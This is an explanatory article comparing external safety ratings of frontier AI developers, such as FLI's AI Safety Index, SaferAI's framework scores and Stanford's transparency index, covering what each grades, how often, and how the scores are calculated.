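# What to Rate and How Often in Safety Assessments of AI Developers

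## What AI safety ratings grade and when

AI safety ratings are grades that outside organisations give to companies building advanced AI for how well those companies find and limit the dangers of their own models. The ratings look much alike, with a letter or percentage beside each company's name, but their makers disagree about what to grade and how often to update the grades. A grade can cover a whole company, only its published safety policy, or one newly released model. It may stand for half a year or longer, while a developer can rewrite its policy and release a new model within days.

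### Developers, frameworks and system cards

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind plainly qualify. It is less clear which other companies do, and raters draw the line in different places. California law uses a version of the term. Senate Bill 53 requires every "large frontier developer" to write, publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks from its models.

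A safety framework is a developer's policy for identifying and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind uses the name Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

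Most of these policies set thresholds. The developer names an ability that would be dangerous, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and commits to testing its models for it. If a model comes close, the developer promises to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) more tightly and to add safeguards before release. Nine of the twelve policies also include conditions under which the company would halt a release. These are all promises about future conduct, and companies revise them. Anthropic describes its framework as a "living document", and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between September 2023 and February 2026, with gaps of six weeks to nearly thirteen months.

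A system card, also called a model card, is a report that a developer publishes with a particular model. It describes which tests the developer ran, how the model did and which safeguards are in place. For example, a framework may say that every new model will be tested for bioweapons knowledge, and the system card shows whether this one was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats a framework as a formal commitment to keep doing something, and a model card as possibly evidence of something a company did once.

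Developers write both kinds of document themselves and choose what goes into them, which is the main reason outsiders want to grade them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) presents itself as a response to calls for external checks instead of reliance on companies' own word. It also acknowledges that the institute cannot independently verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Such a rating is therefore closer to a disciplined reading of public documents, supplemented by survey answers and press investigations, than to an inspection.

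Stelling and colleagues expect other benefits too. Once one company has committed to outside auditors, its rivals will find it harder to argue that doing so is impractical. A poor public score may also hurt a company's standing with recruits or regulators, and the company can use a detailed score to see which gaps to close. Investors and businesses that build products on these models have their own reasons to consult the scores. Frameworks are also starting to matter legally, because Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although what would count as a violation remains unclear.

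Zach Stein-Perlman, who built two ratings on his own, is less hopeful. He wrote in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that companies' test results would probably not affect their safeguards or release decisions much in practice. A grade for testing is less useful if the testing doesn't change what a company does.

### The main ratings and their schedules

Five terms make the ratings easier to compare. The rated unit is the company, document or model release being graded. Cadence is how often the rater renews the grade, whether on fixed dates, continuously or after set events such as a new release. An edition is one dated issue of a recurring rating, and its evidence cutoff is the date after which the rater considers no new evidence. An indicator is a single question or criterion on which the rater scores a developer, such as whether it pays outsiders who find safety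 flaws in its models.

The evidence cutoff and the publication date are easy to confuse. For its Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose companies partly from a leaderboard dated 11 April, sent them a survey on 20 April, stopped counting evidence on 3 June and published the report in July. The report therefore described the industry as it stood about a month before publication.

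The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades whole companies in its AI Safety Index. FLI describes the index as twice-yearly and has published four editions, in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. In the latest, a panel of outside experts assigned letter grades to nine developers, based on 37 indicators in six domains. The company grade includes assessments of narrower units. One domain covers the developer's safety framework and uses indicators from SaferAI, which is loosely a rival rater. Two more domains depend heavily on the developer's flagship model, the one model that represents the company in the rating. On 2 December 2026, FLI's home page listed no edition newer than Summer 2026. If FLI keeps to last year's timing, a winter edition is due in December.

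SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, grades only the written framework. Its assessors, Stelling and colleagues, left out system cards and research papers, even where these might describe better practice than the framework does. They scored each document against 65 weighted criteria and keep the method fixed, so that later scores can be used to tell whether the document got stronger or weaker. When a company revised its framework during scoring, they re-scored the affected criteria. Their published assessment uses the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy because the February 2026 version arrived after the assessment had closed. SaferAI has since updated its ratings. FLI's July 2026 report dates the latest update to that same month, and no later one has come to light.

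Rating documents also limits which companies can be rated, because SaferAI cannot score a company that has no framework. Four of the nine developers that FLI graded in 2026 (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) are not among the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Those twelve include Cohere, NVIDIA and others that FLI did not grade.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (FMTI, 2025) grades only how much a developer discloses. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products run; CRFM is Stanford's research centre on such models.) Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton score companies on 100 indicators, which cover subjects such as training data, the make-up of the model and how people use it. Because the index measures openness rather than safety, a company that candidly described weak safeguards could in principle score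 well. Editions came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The researchers revised the indicators for the 2025 edition, partly so that more would cover the companies and fewer the technology alone. They ask each company to submit a report on its own practices. Six of the thirteen companies in the 2025 edition did not submit one, so the researchers gathered the information on those companies themselves.

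Stein-Perlman's two projects ran on a looser schedule. The first, AI Lab Watch, began in April 2024 without funding or staff. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes collecting actions that frontier developers could take to make AI safer, then evaluating the developers on them, so the rated unit is the company. Stein-Perlman later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch but was uneasy about its percentages, and in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* called the site mostly a collection of information. One commenter wanted the percentages removed, arguing that nobody could say what 50% meant. A designer of the site replied that the numbers helped people find the interesting parts of a huge amount of prose.

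The other project, AI Safety Claims, assessed individual model releases. Stein-Perlman read each company's most recent model card, picked out the claim that the model lacked some dangerous ability, and checked whether the reported tests supported it. The project was behind from the start, as its launch post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, covered Anthropic's Claude 3.7 although the card for Claude 4 was already out. In a notice on AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman announced that maintenance would end as of September 2025 but might later resume or be handed over to someone else. FLI dates the last update of AI Safety Claims to September 1, 2025.

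| Rating | Rated unit | Cadence | Latest edition or update | Evidence cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI AI Safety Index | Company | Twice a year | Summer 2026 (July 2026) | 3 June 2026 |
| SaferAI's ratings | Safety framework | Irregular updates | July 2026, the latest known | No single date; the published assessment closed before Anthropic's February 2026 revision |
| FMTI | Company, for its disclosures | Irregular: 2023, 2024, 2025 | December 2025 | None given on the index's main page |
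| AI Lab Watch | Company | Rolling, until September 2025 | 15 September 2025 | No fixed date |
| AI Safety Claims | Model release, through its system card | Rolling, until September 2025 | 1 September 2025 | No fixed date |

Others have since taken up comparing individual models. On 2 December 2026, Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* on a tracker that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents, carrying out tasks on their own. Its makers examine what a model does, whereas Stein-Perlman examined what a company wrote about it.

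### One week at an invented developer

Suppose that a developer called Halyard, which all of these raters cover, releases a new flagship model on Monday 12 October 2026. The system card describes a thorough set of tests and concludes that the model is below every danger threshold. That Thursday, Halyard publishes a revised safety framework, which replaces the statement that the company *will* pause a release if its safeguards prove inadequate with one that it *may consider* pausing.

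No published grade has changed by Friday. The FLI grade that a journalist would look up that day is based on evidence up to 3 June, when Halyard had an older model and a firmer promise in place.

SaferAI's rating would reflect Thursday's change to Halyard's pausing commitment. Stelling and colleagues score discretionary wording below a firm commitment, so Halyard would lose points on the criteria that deal with pausing, and Monday's system card would not offset the loss, however good it was. Readers could see which sentence lowered the score. SaferAI has not updated its ratings on a regular schedule, so the change might appear within weeks or not until well into 2027.

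FLI would record both events later and together. If it publishes in December and stops collecting evidence about a month beforehand, as it did in the summer, the whole week falls before the cutoff. The panel would probably lower Halyard's grade for safety frameworks and might raise its grade for risk assessment. Any changes would show in the domain grades, but they could cancel out in the overall grade, which averages the domains. A reader who saw only the overall grade might conclude that nothing had happened at Halyard that autumn.

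The FMTI researchers would mainly be interested in what Halyard told the public about the new model, such as its size or training data. A company does not become less transparent by weakening a policy openly, so the loosened promise would probably lower Halyard's score little or not at all. The last two editions of the index came out nineteen months apart. At that interval, the next would appear in the summer of 2027, and Halyard might well have replaced the model by then.

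A rater of releases could move fastest, because the system card is out on the first day. AI Safety Claims existed to check statements like Halyard's, that the model is below every threshold, against the reported results. But the site has been idle since September 2025, so it would have no entry for Halyard's model. AI Lab Watch, which might have registered both events within days, is idle too. The makers of the new tracker could run the model and record its behaviour, but Thursday's edit would not affect their results, since changing a policy document does not alter a model that is already out.

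The order of events within the week also matters to anyone who grades the release against the developer's own promises. The stricter framework was still in force on Monday, so a rater could fairly ask whether Halyard had met it. If Halyard had loosened the framework on Monday and released the model on Thursday, the rater would have judged the same model and the same tests against an easier standard.

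## The case for rating the whole company

At Halyard, the invented developer, the same managers approved Monday's release and Thursday's softer policy. A rater who grades only models or only policies misses one of those decisions. A company produces both its models and its documents, and the people who run it decide how much testing is enough, when to release and which promises to keep. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue for measuring companies as well as their technology for much the same reason, because companies make the core decisions and their incentives influence where the technology goes.

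Companies also have reputations to protect. FLI hopes that visible, comparable grades will push them towards higher standards while competition rewards putting profit first. Its chair, Max Tegmark, says in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute's survey already affects discussions inside the companies, and notes that more than half of them now answer it. But answering a survey is weak evidence of safer conduct, and xAI, which had answered before, did not this time.

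### Conduct that no model or document covers

Whistleblower protection, meaning how a company treats staff who report dangers, is probably the clearest example. In its Summer 2026 index of nine companies, FLI found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta shared details of its policy, which FLI's reviewers thought reasonable on paper. They marked Meta down anyway because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. A rater who read only the policy would have missed this, and nobody would look for it in a system card.

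Developers also use new models in-house before releasing them to the public. OpenAI told FLI that outside testers finished their safety tests only after a period of broad internal use, whereas Meta reported that its outside tests came first. A mistake during that period could be serious because staff may give an internal model access to code and systems that no customer could reach. A rating that begins at public release would come too late to catch such a mistake.

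Whether to grade lobbying is more debatable. FLI grades companies on how they engage with AI safety laws, and its reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing California's Senate Bill 53 and for reversing its position on Illinois legislation within a month. A company could oppose a badly drafted bill and still run its models carefully, so grading lobbying measures something different from safe engineering. But if the grade is meant to show how responsibly a company behaves, it is hard to justify leaving out its attempts to influence the laws it will have to follow.

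### How FLI arrives at a grade

FLI begins with 37 indicators. It kept 35 from the previous edition and added two, on serious safety incidents and on military use. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety covers a company's plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

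FLI then picks the companies, looking for developers with highly capable models and continued investment in new ones. It includes at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when FLI chose, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment.

FLI staff next collect the evidence and sort it into grading sheets with an entry for each company under each indicator. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the company survey, which has 35 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing. The sheets also summarise Chinese regulation, so that reviewers do not mark a Chinese company down simply for lacking the kind of voluntary policy common in the United States.

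On 3 June FLI sent the sheets to seven outside reviewers, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company a letter grade against an absolute standard. In risk assessment, for example, an A requires comprehensive, independently reviewed testing, and an F means no credible assessment. FLI sets no weights within a domain, so a reviewer who thinks outside testing matters far more than bug bounties can grade accordingly. FLI averages the reviewers' grades into a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores into the overall grade.

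The last step gives every domain the same weight, so the four governance indicators together count as much as the ten on information sharing. If reviewers weighed the indicators within each domain equally, each governance indicator would make up about 4.2% of the overall grade and each information-sharing indicator about 1.7%. The actual weights are unknown, because reviewers use their own judgment and FLI keeps individual grades confidential. The choice of reviewers therefore matters. Axios notes that several of them share significant concerns about advanced AI, and that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk.

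Outsiders can at least check the final average. FLI uses the American grade-point scale, on which a B is worth 3.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. Anthropic received a C+ for risk assessment, B- for current harms, B- for safety frameworks, D+ for existential safety, B for governance and B+ for information sharing:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. The same sum for the other eight companies also comes out below the published figure every time.

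| Company | Average of the six domain letters | Published score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | 0.11 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | 0.06 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | 0.27 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The gaps probably arise because FLI averages the exact domain scores but rounds each one down when it prints the letter. A domain score of 2.6 would appear as a C+, which a reader converts back to 2.3. Rounding to the nearest letter would raise some scores and lower others, and could explain a gap of at most 0.25 for Z.ai, whose actual gap is 0.31. The overall letters also fit rounding down, since FLI prints a C+ for Anthropic's 2.66, which is much closer to a B-.

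Rounding down also gives OpenAI a C, though its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 short of a C+. FLI gives OpenAI a C in its table of results but a C+ in the text just above it. Readers shouldn't put much weight on a one-step difference between letter grades.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index turns to organisations

The FMTI's 2025 revision also focused more on the company. Wan and colleagues made this change because they think the index has a distinctive role in studying AI companies as organisations, while most measurement in the field deals with what models can do. One new indicator covers how the company organises the employees who build and deploy its models, and another covers its roadmap for upcoming models or products. A new group of indicators called Accountability covers whether some body reviews important issues before a model is released, whether the company discloses a whistleblower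 protection policy, and what it has promised governments.

That makes five points out of 100, so the shift is modest. FLI's governance domain alone makes up a sixth of its overall grade. A developer earns the FMTI's whistleblower point by disclosing a policy, while FLI's reviewers also consider how good the policy is and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Wan and colleagues also still scored each company on one flagship model, such as Claude 4 for Anthropic or o3 for OpenAI.

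Wan and colleagues' results offer some support for rating the whole company. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, and they conclude that openness mostly reflects how much priority a company gives it. If so, a company's habits should show up in all its releases. The index cannot confirm this because it scores only one model per company, so a low score could reflect a secretive company or just a secretive release. Scoring two or three models from each developer would be a better test.

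### Regulating companies instead of models

Lawyers have a similar dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that American law on frontier AI should apply to large developers themselves. The usual alternatives are to regulate particular models or uses of AI.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of a model-based law is Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by spending more computation on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. Counting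 the calculations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a training run that fails and restarts should count twice, and whether to include the computation used to produce artificial training data.

All this concerns which companies a law covers, which is less of a problem for raters because they can choose companies by hand. The part of the argument about risks that come from no particular model applies better to ratings. A thief might steal a secret training method and build a powerful model elsewhere. An unvetted employee could sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers could quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such things. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a developer with two models, one a highly capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology, the other much weaker but trained on dangerous biological data. Tests of each model alone might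 look reassuring, even though the two together could be a serious threat.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than drug manufacturing, since developers keep changing their systems and attackers keep finding new ways in. American law regulates drugs largely one product at a time, because a manufacturer's mistake does not usually make a pill that has already left the factory more dangerous. A bank provides a continuing service, so a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

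The comparison works well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer can't repair or withdraw a downloaded copy, which makes an open-weight model more like the pill.

As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. These developers might report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities they had found, and again whenever they made a major risky decision. Nobody would then have to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one, as raters must when they rate each release.

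Ball and Ramakrishnan expect two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay under the limit. But courts and regulators can already treat businesses under common control as one, and so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be easy to spot. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers too small for the law to cover. They reply that the largest developers would still need special attention, and admit that they have no very good answer for the rest. Company ratings have the same gap, since an index of nine companies doesn't cover a tenth that has just released something dangerous.

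US officials are also interested in oversight at this level. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is actively considering an industry self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every frontier developer.

### What an auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what judging a whole company would involve. It calls for independent auditors to check developers' safety claims using confidential information, and it treats the company as a whole as the most important level of analysis. An audit could look at one part of a company, but the auditor should interpret the findings in light of the rest.

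Their reason is a mistake they call an abstraction error, in which someone judges one part correctly and then treats the verdict as if it applied to the whole. It can happen in several ways:

- An auditor examines the public flagship and misses a riskier model that the company uses internally or has built for one customer.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit, so the system that people use is no longer the one the auditor tested.
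- Each component is safe alone, but the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still help with them as part of a larger automated system.
- The public product is secure while the servers that store the model's weights are poorly protected. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without any of the company's safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues would therefore have auditors combine evidence on models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Records of how a company uses its chips, for example, could reveal a large training run that it never announced. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

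Rating the whole company depends on access. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Auditors need deeper access to draw firm conclusions about the organisation, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

The best examples of company-level risks, such as weak protection for model weights or poor vetting of staff, are among the hardest to assess from public sources. FLI acknowledges that it cannot assess what companies spend on securing their weights, because they rarely disclose it. The argument for rating whole companies is therefore stronger for auditors with internal access than for panels that rely on published documents.

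The agreement among these proposals is also less impressive than it looks, because some of the same people worked on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists Ball and Ramakrishnan among its 48 authors, along with Rishi Bommasani, who helped write the FMTI, and Robert Trager, who sits on FLI's panel. Being listed does not commit an author to every claim in the paper, but the four groups are not independent.

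### Averages, flagships and open models

An obvious complaint about company grades is that they average things that have little to do with each other. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for existential safety, and a reader can't see that gap from the overall grade. Strength in one domain can also make up for failure in another. If xAI raised its information-sharing grade from D to OpenAI's B-, its overall score would rise from 0.65 to about 0.93. Its overall grade would go from F to D- without any improvement in its testing or safeguards.

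Defenders can point out that FLI publishes all six domain grades beside the overall one, so anyone who wants the detail can have it. This is a fair answer for careful readers, but it is less help to people who get the results from the news, where the overall grades come first. Still, the problem comes from averaging, and a rater could grade a company on six subjects without averaging the grades. Brundage and colleagues hope for something more ambitious, a structured argument that combines the evidence into one picture of a company's risks, but they say this still needs research.

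The flagship problem is harder to fix. The risk assessment domain in FLI's index examines companies' current flagship models, and four of the nine indicators for current harms are sets of benchmark results for single models. With even weights, up to about a quarter of a company's overall grade would be a rating of one model rather than of the company.

The evidence about a company also doesn't always concern the same model. For xAI, the reviewers saw risk evidence on Grok 4.1, benchmark results for Grok 4.3 and details of other safeguards for Grok 4.2. Meta's Muse Spark had no results on any of the four sets of benchmarks, so Meta's D- for current harms had to come from other evidence, including a $375 million penalty in New Mexico, where a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children. The verdict is much stronger evidence about Meta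 as a company than about Muse Spark.

For Anthropic, FLI graded Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, under restricted access. FLI describes in its introduction how Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and notes in its grading sheets that the National Security Agency was using the model. Reviewers could see comparisons with Mythos in the evidence on Opus 4.7, but they were not grading Mythos. This is close to the first error on Brundage and colleagues' list.

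A company's flagship model is a poor sample of how the company works, because the company has the most reason to be careful with its most visible model. Supporters of company ratings might reasonably answer that the flagship is still a sample, and that most of the grade comes from elsewhere. A better reply is that raters should gather more evidence about the company, including its restricted and internal models, rather than rate a narrower unit. Until they can get that evidence, they could at least follow a suggestion from Brundage and colleagues and state what a reader must assume for the model they examined to represent the whole company.

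Mistral, which came last in the index, told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open models, because the businesses that download them decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. The complaint has some merit, since one of FLI's indicators counts against companies that release their weights without protection against tampering, although another gives credit for letting customers run models privately. But Mistral also received an F for governance and an F for safety frameworks, and it could publish a framework or a whistleblowing policy without closing its models. Although its customers may well control what happens after the download, Mistral alone decides what to train, how to test it and whether to release it.

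## The case for rating the written safety framework

Mistral promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Seoul commitments, a set of voluntary pledges from a 2024 AI summit. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) signed them too. Twelve signatories later published a framework, but Stelling and colleagues name six that had not, including Mistral and Z.ai.

Anyone can establish that failure by reading the framework, which is much of the appeal of rating frameworks. Because a framework is public and dated, a rater can quote it line by line and put the same questions to every company's text. If a company later revises its framework, raters can compare the new wording with the old and see, for example, that "will" has been replaced with "may". Anthropic even publishes marked-up copies of some versions of its policy to show what changed. By contrast, outsiders may never learn that a company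 has cut its security budget.

Governments have also begun to rely on these documents. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes them as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A developer can show that it complies with the EU act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Someone has to judge whether the framework meets them, and rating frameworks publicly is good practice for making that judgment.

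### The 2024 rubric

GovAI researchers Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made this last point when only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer called Magic had published frameworks. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, they argued that regulators might one day have to assess frameworks and would need time to learn how. They also worried about "safety washing", in which a company overstates how good its framework is and most of the public can't tell.

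Their rubric has seven criteria in three groups:

- **Effectiveness:** would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? Graders look at its credibility, meaning the evidence that its thresholds and safeguards would work, and at its robustness, meaning how well it allows for mistakes and surprises.
- **Adherence:** will the company follow it? Graders consider whether the commitments are feasible, whether the company is likely to comply, and whether the responsible staff have enough resources and independence.
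- **Assurance:** can outsiders check? Graders consider how clearly the company explains its commitments and whether third parties examine them.

Twenty-one indicators specify the criteria, and graders give each criterion a letter from A to F. The graders could be independent experts answering a survey, or auditors with access to confidential information. A third option is a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then grade again.

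Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. They point out that a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise, even with an A for everything else. For raters who still want one number, they suggest giving each of the three groups a weight and multiplying the weighted scores, so that a very low score in any group pulls down the overall score. But the weights would not affect the ranking, because they would scale every company's overall score by the same amount. A rater who wanted one group to count for more would have to use the weights as exponents.

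A bigger difficulty is that graders can't judge several of the indicators from a framework. They have to decide whether the company has the necessary expertise, whether it spends enough on the work and whether the product team can interfere. Alaga and colleagues say that audits would be particularly useful for four of the seven criteria. A grader who properly applied their rubric, which is nominally for documents, would therefore be rating much of the company.

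### SaferAI's method

Stelling and colleagues avoided this by scoring only what a company has written down. They took their 65 criteria from earlier work at SaferAI that adapts risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** which dangers the company considers, how it looks for new ones and how it thinks they could lead to harm.
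- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept, and which test results would show that a model was getting too close.
- **Risk treatment:** how the company protects model weights, prevents misuse and guards against losing control of a model, and how it checks that these measures still work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

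A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the company doesn't mention the subject, 50% means coverage is moderately good but has important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. The scores are closer together at both ends because distinguishing no mention from a passing mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers.

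One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score, checking the reasoning and whether similar wording received similar scores at different companies. The twelve companies received 780 scores in total, each with supporting quotations, an explanation and advice on how to improve. The commentary is more than 100,000 words long and covers about 100 pages of policy.

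Amazon's framework shows how assessors score a company's wording. One criterion requires a company to define its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, for every kind of danger. It can do so in words, for instance by describing an outcome it will not allow. Amazon never does this directly. It comes closest when it defines its danger thresholds as capabilities "that could cause severe public safety risks". The assessors decided that this implied a tolerance without stating one, so they gave Amazon 25% and advised it to state the maximum risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. Meta received 75% on the same criterion because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.

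Two companion criteria require a tolerance that is partly or wholly in numbers, and Amazon scored zero on both. The three scores average 8.3%. That average makes up 80% of the mark for setting a tolerance. The other 20% is for how the company arrived at it, where Amazon also scored zero, so the mark is 6.7%. Setting a tolerance counts for 35% of the risk analysis dimension. The remaining 65% is for turning the tolerance into working thresholds, and there Amazon scored about 21.7%:

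0.35 × 6.7 + 0.65 × 21.7 = 16.4

Amazon's scores for the four dimensions are therefore 11, 16, 23 and 21%, which average 18%.

The sentence about severe risks affects only about 2.3% of the total score. If Amazon rewrote it well enough to match Meta's 75%, its overall score would rise by 1.2 points, so no company can earn a good rating by improving one paragraph. But the weights are debatable. A company can earn up to 5 points out of 100 for giving good reasons for the risks it leaves out, and at most 3.25 for a policy of halting development when its safeguards fall short. Many readers would give the halting policy more weight. Stelling and colleagues chose the weights by their own judgment of what matters, but they publish them, so critics can at least recalculate the results with different weights.

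### The results

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
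| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |

These scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard from industries with decades of practice. On some criteria, no company scores above zero. No company expresses its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, for example. Stelling and colleagues estimate that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, and this score is a better guide to what is feasible now.

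The paper also gives this figure as 51% in its discussion and conclusion, and as 52% in an appendix. Most of the difference comes from risk analysis, where the imaginary company's score appears as 39%, 30% or 28%. The component scores support 39%. The 28% is OpenAI's own score, and a company that combined every company's best answers should score higher than that.

The imaginary company would score highest on governance, at 75%. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a management committee for AI risk, OpenAI has a safety committee on its board, and Anthropic has detailed protections for staff who report violations. Other companies could copy all of these now. The 39% for risk analysis is harder to improve by copying because nobody has yet worked out, for instance, how to justify a numerical limit on how often attackers may get past a model's safeguards.

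The ranking is less reliable than the general picture. A plain average of the four dimensions puts xAI half a point ahead of NVIDIA before rounding. If SaferAI multiplied the dimensions instead, as Alaga and colleagues suggest for their three groups, NVIDIA's total would be about a third higher than xAI's, because xAI scores only 5% for risk treatment. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. It discloses this, and the framework scored only 24%, but a rater should probably let someone else score a document it helped to write.

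Some individual scores are inconsistent too, and readers can find these mistakes only because SaferAI publishes its working. G42's score for internal auditing is 10% in one passage, 25% in two others and 50% in the appendix, which seems to contain figures from an earlier round.

### Why SaferAI stopped counting system cards

SaferAI based its first ratings, in October 2024, on everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers. It graded companies out of five, and none scored above four, its mark for strong risk management, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. For the 2025 ratings, it counted only frameworks.

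Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind, which had fallen just behind Meta, complained that the new report did not take all its safety efforts into account. The complaint is accurate, but Stelling and colleagues left out the other efforts on purpose and give three reasons.

One argument for rating the written framework is that a system card or paper may describe a one-off rather than a lasting commitment. Supporters of this approach cite a 2022 paper in which Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, where testers search a model for unpredicted harms. If the practice is missing from Anthropic's current framework, it may have been an experiment that the company has since dropped. This is a good reason to ignore old research, but a weaker reason to ignore the system card of a model in current use, because the card records what the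 company did, while the framework records only what it intends to do.

A commitment may not last, either. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes in a personal capacity that Anthropic could always revise its policy. The company had warned from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic has issued four more versions since the one Karnofsky discusses. A framework commits a company to a practice only until the next version, though that may still be longer than a system card stays relevant.

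Rating only the framework is also fairer to small companies. Large companies publish far more, so a rater who counts everything may reward volume. Volume also helps within a framework. Amazon spends nearly three pages on its security arrangements and scores 74% for protecting model weights, while xAI says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scores zero. xAI's score may reflect poor security or just a shorter description. But the narrower scope still helps smaller firms, because any company can add three pages to a policy and few can fund a large research programme. A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria.

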